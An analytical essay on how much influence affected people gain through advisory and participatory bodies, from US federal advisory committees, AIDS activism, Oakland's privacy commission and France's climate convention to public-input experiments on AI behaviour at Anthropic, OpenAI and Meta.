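Closing all these routes would be a mistake. Officials would make worse decisions if they had to charter a committee before calling an engineer, and contractors' panels can review science carefully. But the routes mostly benefit people whom officials already know, such as a vendor's lobbyist who can get a private meeting. A rejected tenant is more likely to depend on the public notice, open session and comment period that only a formal committee has to provide.

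Young's ruling on the Climate Working Group narrowed the exceptions slightly, because he looked at what the group had written and disregarded the government's label for it. That should make officials more careful about describing a report with policy conclusions as an exchange of information. The ruling would not help if officials had instead asked the same five authors for five separate papers.

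### Three rounds of cuts

A committee can follow every rule and still be abolished. Presidents have ordered large cuts three times since 1993, and the first two orders set quotas. In 1993, Bill Clinton told agencies to end at least a third of the committees that no statute required. In June 2019, Donald Trump also told agencies to end a third of their discretionary committees, with some exemptions, and set a limit of 350 for those that remained. Joe Biden revoked Trump's order in January 2021.

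In his order of 19 February 2025, Trump set no quota but named several committees to close at once, including one on long COVID and one on health equity, and asked officials to identify other "unnecessary" ones. A quota is crude because an agency with three useful committees must still close one, but the agency chooses which. Naming the committees gives the White House more power, which fits the evidence that agencies had advised against some of the closures.

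Counts of the closures vary with what people include. NPR cites a *Nature* analysis that found more than 100 science-focused committees terminated in Trump's second term. It also cites the Union of Concerned Scientists, which counted 150 at science agencies in 2025 alone. Public Citizen calculated that more than a quarter of health-related committees had shut down by March 2026. The last two counts come from critics of the closures, but they are roughly in line with Bloomberg Law's figure of about 160 across the whole government.

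### The reasons officials gave

The White House told NPR that the closed committees "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but did not explain individual cases. The claim is surely true of some committees in a system with a thousand of them. It fits the long COVID committee less well. That committee's 14 members never met, so officials could have judged it redundant in advance but had no record from which to judge it ineffective.

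GSA's procurement committee was founded in 2022 to advise on sustainable purchasing. In about October 2024 it began a second phase, on how the government could use AI responsibly to become more efficient. Only about four months later, on 25 February 2025, its 20 members learned by email that it had been disbanded. The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order* quotes the message, which contained no criticism of the committee's work and cited the President's policy of reducing "waste, fraud, abuse, and inflation" and promoting American freedom and innovation.

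One former member, an AI specialist who asked to remain anonymous, suspected another motive: the administration wanted to rewrite the government's purchasing rules, and the committee's recommendations might have got in the way. The timing fits this guess, but it fits a general cull equally well.

The Fulcrum also seems to be mistaken in describing the committee as statutory, a status that would have made its closure unlawful. FACA is a statute that governs committees, but it doesn't require any particular one to exist, and GSA appears to have created this one at its own discretion. The members therefore probably had no legal protection.

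When a committee ends, officials sometimes lose practical knowledge. Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher, served on a committee on preventing infections in hospitals until the administration ended it. She told NPR that CDC staff already knew what the research showed. But they do not work in hospitals, so they may not see what it takes to apply a finding on a ward. The committee had been working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that survives on hospital surfaces.

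### Committees that officials can only empty

Committees required by statute, which make up more than half of the total, are safer because only Congress can abolish them. But a president can still remove all their members. Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation and advise the President and Congress. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that all 22 members received dismissal emails on 24 April 2026, with no explanation. Their six-year terms were staggered to prevent complete turnover. The board was due to meet on 5 May, and members said it was about to release a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China.

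The board had also lost access to information before it lost its members. It has a legal duty to approve the foundation's budget, but several members said the White House budget office had told the foundation's leaders not to share spending plans with them. If so, the statute gave the board more power than any FACA committee has but did not ensure that it got the figures it needed to use that power.

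A few affected people have advisory committee seats by law. The statute for the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines reserves places for representatives of injured children, so an agency cannot give those places to doctors even if it would prefer to. Officials still have to appoint the parents, call a meeting and leave them in office long enough to take part.

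## Comparison with bodies that gave affected people power

A parent with a reserved seat on a federal advisory committee can only advise, but some other bodies have given affected people a stronger role. US law gives patients a majority on the boards of community health centres, and gives people with HIV a share in deciding how cities spend federal money on their care. In Oakland, California, city staff must take a new surveillance tool to a citizens' commission before the council votes on it. In France, the government asked 150 people chosen by lot to draft climate measures. If lack of formal power is the main weakness of advisory committees, members of these bodies should have changed more decisions than advisory committee members have.

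### AIDS activists and US drug trials

AIDS activists started with no formal power. The FDA approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in early 1987, but joining a clinical trial was often the only way to get anything newer. Trials commonly gave some patients a placebo, and many turned away people who were taking other medicines. ACT UP, an activist group founded in New York in 1987, held mass protests at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 and at the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, in May 1990.

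AIDS activists could force officials to meet them by protesting, but protest could not make statisticians accept their views on trial design. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, traces how the activists became credible enough to change the way researchers worked. They learned the language of virology and statistics, and established themselves as spokespeople for people with HIV, whom researchers needed as volunteers. They also linked moral objections to scientific ones and took sides in existing scientific debates.

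The dispute over whether trial participants could take other medicines combined all of these. A trial that banned them could force a patient to choose between the study and a drug that might prevent pneumonia. Activists objected that such bans were cruel, and that they were bad science because desperate patients would take the drug secretly and spoil the results. Some statisticians already thought that trials should look more like ordinary medical practice, so the activists had allies within the profession.

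By the early 1990s activists had seats on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federally funded network that ran many of the studies. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients and let them keep taking more of their usual medicines. A "parallel track" let people who could not join a trial get some experimental drugs. In 1992 the FDA adopted accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness on early signs of benefit, such as immune cell counts, while the company keeps testing it. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's later book in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that these conflicts "fundamentally transformed how the FDA operates".

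This is good evidence of influence, because the activists had made their demands in public and the rules then moved in their direction. But drug companies also wanted faster approval, as did officials in the Reagan and Bush administrations who favoured lighter regulation, and the FDA had already widened access to unapproved drugs in 1987, before the largest protests. The changes in who could join a trial are stronger evidence, since companies and deregulators had no obvious reason to press for them.

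By the time AIDS activists got committee seats, they knew the subject, and researchers knew that patients could ruin a trial by dropping out or sharing pills. A patient whom officials appoint to an FDA panel today lacks that leverage.

Learning the science also separated some activists from others in the movement. Those who mastered it were disproportionately white, educated, middle-class men. Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, follows these divisions into the 1990s. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP treatment specialists, urged the FDA not to approve saquinavir, a new type of AIDS drug, without a larger trial. The proposed delay appalled other activists. Both sides included people with HIV, and the FDA could have cited either as representing patients.

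### Councils that divide up federal HIV money

In 1990 Congress passed the Ryan White Act to pay for the care of people with HIV. In the cities with the most cases, a planning council decides how much of the money goes to each type of service, such as medical care, housing or transport, but it cannot choose which clinics get the contracts.

The Act reserves at least 33 per cent of the seats for people who use the funded services and have no job or other formal tie with an organisation the programme pays. In Boston, the mayor picks members to reflect the race, ethnicity and gender of people affected by the local epidemic, according to the city's *Ryan White Planning Council Memberships*.

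On a council of 30, ten seats are reserved for service users, so even if they all agree, they need six more votes for a majority. Many of the other members run or work for HIV services. They may want the same total budget as the users but disagree with them about whether to move money from dental care to housing.

Service users can also find it hard to use the seats they have. *Planning Council/Planning Body Assessment Webinar*, a set of training slides, lists a perception that other members hold most of the power and an assumption that patients cannot cope with increasingly complex decisions. Reserved seats also turn over when a funded organisation hires a service user from the council, because that person no longer qualifies and the council has to recruit again.

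Massachusetts also had boards of people with HIV that advised the state under a different part of the Act but did not divide up the money. *Choices and Voices*, an assessment of these boards, found that the state agency and the members both valued patients' role in policy, but that the ways to put it into practice were not always clear or available. Members wanted more training and more contact with the state's HIV staff. Planning councils avoid part of this problem because their vote settles how the money is split. But neither source compares what service users wanted with where the money went, so the councils' power is much better documented than patients' influence within them.

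### Health centres with a patient majority

Community health centres treat mainly low-income patients in places with too few doctors. *Chapter 20*, guidance from HRSA, the federal agency that funds them, requires each centre to have a governing board of nine to 25 members, at least 51 per cent of them patients of the centre. By statute, the board approves the budget, chooses the services and appoints the director. These powers put it near the top of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, far above any committee under FACA.

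The patients on the board must, as a group, reflect the people the centre serves in factors "such as race, ethnicity, and sex", but income is not among the examples. A retired banker who has her check-ups at the centre counts towards the 51 per cent just as an uninsured cleaner does.

Researchers combined four years of federal records on health centre board members with labour and health statistics, and sorted the members into non-patients, patients unlike the typical patient, and patients who resembled one. The last group was a minority. On a 25-member board with the required minimum of 13 patients, ordinary patients lose their majority if even one of the 13 is a banker. Centres probably choose such patients for practical rather than cynical reasons. A board has to read accounts and hire executives, and a patient who is also a professional satisfies the rule and brings those skills.

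It is less clear whether patient majorities change decisions. Some clinics also have patient advisory councils, which can only make suggestions. Evaluations suggest that these councils have improved educational leaflets and clinics' physical space, and have had some effect on clinical care and leaders' priorities. A survey of health centre leaders found that front-line staff were unclear about how a patient's role on a governing board differed from the role on an advisory council. If staff cannot tell the two roles apart, some boards with the power to set a budget may in practice only be making suggestions.

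### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland's commission has less power than a health centre board but has left a much fuller record. It grew out of organised resistance to a 2013 plan to expand a city surveillance centre, according to the Policing Project's *Oakland Prioritizes Front-End Accountability on Privacy and Surveillance*. The mayor and the eight council members each choose one of its nine commissioners. The rules do not reserve a seat for the residents police monitor most closely with cameras.

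Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires staff to notify the commission's chair before applying for a grant to buy new surveillance technology. It also requires them, before going to the council, to give the commission a proposed policy for using the technology and a report on its likely impact, the alternatives they considered and any known problems other cities have had. The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy, and staff must put any changes it proposes before the council. The commission cannot block a proposal by delaying, because staff can go ahead if it makes no recommendation within 90 days.

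The ordinance is some evidence of influence. According to its preamble, the commission had recommended more reporting on data shared with outsiders and on the race of people identified through surveillance, and the ordinance includes both requirements. It also bans the city from using face recognition and predictive policing software, but the preamble does not attribute those bans to the commission.

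For several years the commission and the council rarely clashed. Cities Today reported that the commission had approved almost every technology it reviewed, with conditions. Its chair, Brian Hofer, said the council had overruled it only once, on a minor point about sharing data. Like the FDA's high agreement rate, this record is weak evidence of influence. The conditions are better evidence if someone checks whether the police follow them. In May 2021 a council committee ordered the police to give the commission audits of how they used licence-plate readers. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reported that the police had still not produced all of the audits by August.

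A serious clash over those same readers came in 2025, when the police wanted a two-year contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras record passing vehicles. In October the commission voted 4–2 against it on privacy grounds, according to Piedmont Exedra, and the following month a council committee split 2–2. Hoodline (2025) reported that two commissioners resigned in frustration before the final vote. The police credited the cameras with helping to solve crimes and pointed to a 42 per cent fall in vehicle theft, though the fall alone does not show that the cameras caused it.

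In December the council approved the contract by 7 votes to 1, overruling the commission on the main question. The contract covered 290 existing cameras and allowed 40 new ones that can turn and zoom, as well as links to privately owned cameras, according to Local News Matters.

The council did not ignore the objections, however. Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network* lists amendments that banned sharing data with immigration authorities, required two officials to approve any new sharing, and ordered quarterly independent audits. These closely match the commission's privacy concerns, though the commission was not solely responsible for them, because protesters, a lawsuit and the deadlocked committee were pushing the council in the same direction. The vote was a partial defeat for the commission, but a simple count of wins and losses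 would record it as a total one.

Then the city failed to sign the contract. In *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026), a local journalist who had regularly asked the police about the contract said it was still unsigned in August. The journalist guessed that the existing cameras were running under an agreement with the state highway patrol. Nobody outside the city government seemed to know why the contract was delayed, so crediting the commission would be rash. Any safeguards that depend on the contract may also be on hold.

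The ordinance's annual reports have given opponents information they can use even after losing the vote. The police report for 2025 showed about 638 million licence plate captures, which dozens of other agencies could search through a simple online form. Meanwhile, the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission has gone back to approving items. Its *June 4 PAC agenda packet* (2026) shows that in April 2026 it sent the council a favourable report on a police surveillance tool, after the police agreed to add a statement that they had found no violations of the city's policy. Its *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission agenda* (2026) shows that in June it voted 5–0 to accept a report on a police request for footage from the public works department's illegal-dumping cameras.

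### Drafting the rule together

Oakland's commissioners react to a policy staff have written, whereas in negotiated rulemaking affected parties help write the first draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes how these parties weigh their priorities and make trade-offs until they have a text they can all accept.

Congress endorsed negotiated rulemaking in 1990 and made it permanent in 1996. A federal agency announces which interests it expects a rule to affect, and people who think it has left them out can apply to join the committee that negotiates the rule. The committee is subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), but the agency promises to use any consensus as its proposed rule, as far as the law allows. The agency then takes public comments as usual.

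Consensus normally means unanimity, so a single tenant could block a draft rule on screening software, whereas one vote in 13 seldom decides anything. But if the talks fail, the agency writes the rule alone, so her veto gives her little bargaining power if she expects that rule to be bad for her. She might also face professional negotiators. *Regulatory Negotiations and Other Rulemaking Processes* (Siegler, 1997) draws on experience of representing the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, in one such negotiation.

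Supporters promised that negotiated rules would be faster to make and less likely to end up in court. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both claims and found no clear reduction in rulemaking time or lawsuits. Opponents had challenged six of the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall. One reason may be that negotiation gives people more to fight about, including who gets a seat and exactly what the parties agreed to.

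With only twelve rules, two fewer lawsuits would have cut the rate from a half to a third. Agencies may also have chosen to negotiate the rules most likely to cause trouble, in which case a high rate of lawsuits is weak evidence about the procedure.

The *Duke Law Journal*'s *Twenty-Eighth Annual Administrative Law Issue* (1997) printed Coglianese's article alongside one by Philip Harter, a lawyer who had championed negotiated rulemaking since the early 1980s, and one by William Funk, who thought it subverted the public interest. Harter later argued that Coglianese had measured the wrong things, for instance by giving a minor court filing the same weight as a serious challenge. Coglianese (2001) replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*.

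Harter's point about filings is fair, but neither side measured what matters most to a tenant, which is whether negotiation gave weaker parties influence. A rule can be written quickly and also avoid lawsuits because the people it hurts had no lawyer. To measure influence, someone would have to compare what the weaker parties asked for with the final rule, and with what the agency would have written on its own. Federal agencies now rarely use the procedure, so new evidence is likely to be scarce.

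### The French climate convention

After protests forced the French government to back down on a carbon tax, President Emmanuel Macron called a citizens' convention on climate. Its 150 members were drawn by lot to match the population on six characteristics, including age, education and region. They met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Their task was to find socially fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030.

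Macron promised to send the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filters" to parliament or a referendum, or to carry them out directly. The prime minister later had to explain that he could not bypass parliament. But the promise still shaped the work, because proposals meant to go straight to a vote had to be written like law. A committee of lawyers helped turn the citizens' ideas into legal text, and the citizens could reject wording that did not match their intentions, as they did with five of 95 drafts.

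The convention produced 149 measures. Estimates of its success vary enormously depending on what people count.

| What counts as success | Measures | Share of 149 |
|---|---|---|
| The president committed to it | 146 | 98% |
| The government implemented it, fully or in modified form | About 106 | 71% |
| The government implemented it as proposed | About 30 | 20% |
| Activists judged it effectively implemented | 15 | 10% |

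The highest figure comes from the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. The two middle figures come from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025). The lowest is the count in *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies?* by Bourdeaud and Ollivier, who campaign for democratic reform.

Most of the disagreement is about modified measures. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation, so a modified measure might keep its aim but no longer be compulsory. Carbone 4's *Climate law analysis* compared the 2021 climate law with the convention's nine measures on ecological farming and found that the law adopted none of them as written. The citizens gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Counting every modified measure as a success therefore seems too generous,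 but it would be wrong to count them all as failures, because a subsidy for home insulation still gets homes insulated.

The best evidence that the convention had influence is that some of its recommendations had not been part of the established political debate, so the government is less likely to have been planning them already. The government also responded more to detailed recommendations, which suggests that the lawyers' help was useful. Later French conventions had a smaller role, and the chair of the 2025 convention on schools told its members on the first day that they would not be writing the law.

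France may be one of the better cases. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concluded that national climate assemblies appeared to have had limited influence on policy so far. It suggested that governments struggle to fit the assemblies' recommendations into the normal policy process. It also noted that policymakers often decide an assembly's format and focus.

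A draw by lot also represents the general public better than it represents a small affected group. If 1 per cent of adults had lost a home because of screening software, a random draw of 150 adults would include one or two of them on average, and none about 22 per cent of the time. Organisers could reserve places for them, but would then have to decide who counts as affected, as every other body here does.

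### What became of proposals in Spanish towns

In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Font, Smith and colleagues followed proposals from 39 local participation exercises in three Spanish regions. These included participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money, as well as planning exercises, citizen advisory councils and one-off consultations, but no minipublics in the French sense.

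The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each exercise, mostly from 2007 to 2011, and used official records, press reports and 162 interviews to establish what had happened to them by 2014. They excluded proposals on which key informants contradicted one another. Councils had fully implemented 36 per cent, partly implemented or modified about 32 per cent, and rejected or abandoned about 32 per cent. This is better than the French result unless modified proposals are counted, in which case the two are close.

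They then estimated how a proposal's chances changed with one characteristic at a time.

| Characteristic | Chance of full implementation | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both politicians and civil servants strongly support it | 46% | 17% |
| It comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |
| It has outside funding | 49% | 31% |
| It challenges existing policy | 26% | 42% |
| It is expensive | 24% | 49% |

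Proposals were most likely to be adopted when they were cheap and officials already liked them. Font and colleagues conclude that many of the adopted proposals would probably have gone ahead without public participation. The 36 per cent adoption rate therefore overstates residents' influence, but proposals without strong official support still had a 17 per cent chance of adoption, which suggests that residents had some influence.

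The success of participatory budgets is more encouraging, because a council that has set money aside for residents is less free to pick and choose. In many of these budgets, residents also monitor how officials carry out the results. Exercises with facilitators, outside consultants and good information also did better, at 45 per cent compared with 24 per cent for those with none of these. Permanent bodies, mostly advisory councils, did not do clearly better than planning exercises. A town's size, wealth and past experience of participation made no detectable difference.

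### Which features go with influence

| Body | What it can do | Who has seats | Best evidence on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS trial committees | Help design trials | Activists, many with HIV | Trial rules changed after activists' demands |
| Ryan White councils | Divide money between services | At least a third are service users | Users' own effect unclear |
| Health centre boards | Control budget, services and director | At least 51% are patients | Few members resemble typical patients; effect unclear |
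| Oakland's commission | Review technology before the council votes | Nine political appointees | New reporting rules; conditions on approvals |
| Negotiated rulemaking | Agree on a proposed rule | Interests the agency identifies | Studies measured time and lawsuits |
| French convention | Draft measures for government | 150 people chosen by lot | Some measures were new to the political debate |
| Spanish participatory budgets | Allocate a set sum | Usually open to residents | 51% chance of full implementation |

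The bodies with the most formal power do not always have the strongest evidence of influence. Health centre boards have the most power but some of the weakest evidence that ordinary patients use it, while AIDS activists changed trials before they had any formal power. Researchers needed the activists' cooperation, and Oakland's police must go through the commission or wait 90 days to get a vote on new technology. Influence seems to be greater when officials cannot easily complete their work without the people affected.

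Detailed proposals also seem to help. AIDS activists criticised particular entry rules for trials, and the French government responded better to measures that the citizens had spelled out. In both cases, people without the relevant training had months or years to learn and experts willing to help them, while a parent who attends four meetings a year about a screening tool has neither that time nor that help.

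Official support had the largest effect in Spain, but it is the hardest feature to design. It also makes the other patterns difficult to interpret, since a supportive mayor is more likely both to fund a good design and to carry out residents' proposals.

These bodies are also not a fair sample. Scholars study ACT UP because it won, and have less reason to write about patients who protested and failed. The French convention cost €6.7 million, far more than most governments spend on any public consultation. Font and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by selecting cases at random from a large list, but they warn that the worst-organised exercises left no documents and never reached the list. They also left out exercises that produced no proposals, which would exclude bodies like the federal long COVID committee.

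## Trials of public input at AI developers

Companies make many alignment decisions without consulting any federal committee. These decisions set the values, rules and limits an AI model should follow. A patient with a seat on a federal committee would still have no say in how a chatbot answers questions about her medicine. Since 2023, several AI developers have asked samples of the public what their models should do, and some technology companies have appointed outside advisers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the trial that came closest to putting the public's own words into a model.

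### Writing a constitution by vote

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. The model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, an AI system judges which answer better fits a principle, and training rewards answers like the preferred one. In theory, anyone who can change the list can therefore change the model. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, argued in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles give people a direct way to steer a model.

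*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment the two organisations ran in 2023. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not track race. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is understandable, but it excludes some affected people, since software can cut off benefits to someone who has never discussed generative AI.

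Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records that participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. Together, participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 38 votes per person.

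The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. This was sensible given what training could do at the time. But the public might well have wanted to discuss whether a company should give a chatbot that power, and the experiment gave them no way to do so.

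To choose among the 275, the researchers did not simply count votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups, of roughly two-thirds and one-third, by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the estimated share of the larger group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the smaller group that agreed:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement that 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other supported would score 0.38. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 because this gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and worried that a very different length might disrupt the training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

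*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, objects that the process amounts to majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the multiplication lets a minority block a statement if its members also vote alike on other statements. But it doesn't protect a minority that Polis has not identified as a group. Suppose 35 of the 708 people in the larger group were benefit claimants, and all of them opposed a statement that everyone else supported. The statement would still score about 0.95 and easily enter the constitution.

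### What the public's constitution changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so they could test how the public's input changed the model, which is impossible with a committee's advice.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

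| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias, nine kinds | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The ratings come from people who chose between two models' answers. A gap of 22 points means they would choose one model's answer about 53 per cent of the time, so the difference in harmlessness is slight. Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant. They also label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is a little uncertain which model was rated less harmful.

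The fall in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access. In a test of political opinions, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, but people answering an opinion survey give their own views.

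None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. Participants also had not ranked their principles, so when two conflicted, which one prevailed depended on the model.

Anthropic said the method "increases representation, accountability, and transparency". The claim about transparency is well supported, because the researchers published the votes and the code they used to build the constitution. The claim about accountability is weaker, since participants had no recourse when Anthropic left most of their rules out of its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic credited the experiment with one addition to the constitution, a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer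 constitution it published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. The public therefore had only a small influence on the products people use, though it clearly influenced a research model.

### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said the results would not be binding. By February 2025 it was running its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people and hoped to consider "much more broad public input".

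The Model Spec is a public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared the rules in this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third were in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices, but did not read the Model Spec.

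OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed with it most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker support for OpenAI's rules than it looks. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random choices would have matched half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have ranked popular answers higher whatever the Model Spec required. Participants could choose only among answers that OpenAI had generated.

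Where participants and the ranker disagreed, OpenAI looked for changes to the rules in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more with participants. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to treat an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read a million people's responses. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

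The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one accepted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new one allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician or party it concerns. The new wording is good evidence that the survey changed the document. The survey probably changed the model's behaviour much less, because this change was what OpenAI calls a clarification, meaning that participants wanted something its principles already supported.

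LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI did not adopt two larger requests. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI agreed to in principle but postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

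The pattern resembles the one in Spanish towns, where councils were more likely to carry out proposals that did not challenge existing policy. OpenAI warned that proposals would be less likely to succeed if they challenged rules with higher authority. The public could most easily change the defaults, which users can often override themselves.

### What the follow-up study kept and lost

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), using criteria that participants in the original study had written or rated, such as "cite evidence" or "avoid stereotypes". After cleaning, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They released the full collection along with a shorter version that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt.

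One prompt came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The answer would most affect the women who apply for the job, who will never see the conversation. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone without scolding. The short version drops both requests and tells the model to warn the manager about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers of only the short version would not know that some participants had asked for a moral objection.

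The full version gives unusual views more weight than the short version does. It weights each criterion by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts only twice as much as an equally strong one rated by one person. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

To test the criteria, 982 people, including 297 newcomers, ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria favoured one of two answers, an individual participant preferred it a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. They therefore predict the group's preferences better than an individual's, and are of limited help to someone whose experience differs from that of most of the group.

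Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as the views of participants, "not OpenAI", and offer them to researchers as a way to study disagreement. They report no resulting change to a product.

### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to the growing ability of its models, which increasingly have to judge situations that their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company said it would keep learning from feedback but did not attribute any of the changes to a survey. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August revision that covered relationships with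 teenage users and false premises in questions, among other things, and that did not credit public input either.

The surveys could still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) claims that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, including feedback from "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, so a researcher who had read the survey responses could have argued for one. But without a list of where each change came from, outsiders cannot check whether this happened. The available evidence gives no good reason to think that public input shaped the five values.

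One change particularly concerns people who do not use ChatGPT. Under the Model Spec, models should control the side effects of their actions, such as deleting someone else's files while tidying up a shared folder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noted that OpenAI had moved this principle from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. According to Claude Opus, an AI model, this made no practical difference, given what users could already do, and the new value of care does require models to consider the people affected. Still, OpenAI was deciding how far a user's wishes should prevail over other people's interests, and non-users might want a say in such decisions.

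### Meta's forums

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI chatbots in October 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. By the end, most participants in each country accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it.

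Meta surveyed people before and after discussion, so it could measure whether the discussion changed their minds, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could do. The surveys don't measure whether participants influenced Meta's decisions. Meta treated the results as guidance for its work on AI, and any effect on a particular chatbot is hard to trace. The conclusion was also convenient for Meta, since remembering conversations and seeming human both make a chatbot more engaging.

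### Company advisory councils

A council of outside advisers can in principle examine a planned product before its release, which a one-off survey cannot do. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council on the ethics of advanced technology. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting, so it never reviewed a product. The employees had no formal say in the membership, but Google needed them, as AIDS researchers had needed patients willing to join trials.

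The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had a longer record. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned in June, and Axon paused the project. The resignations, or the publicity around them, may have influenced Axon more than the board's vote did, though the plan had many other critics.

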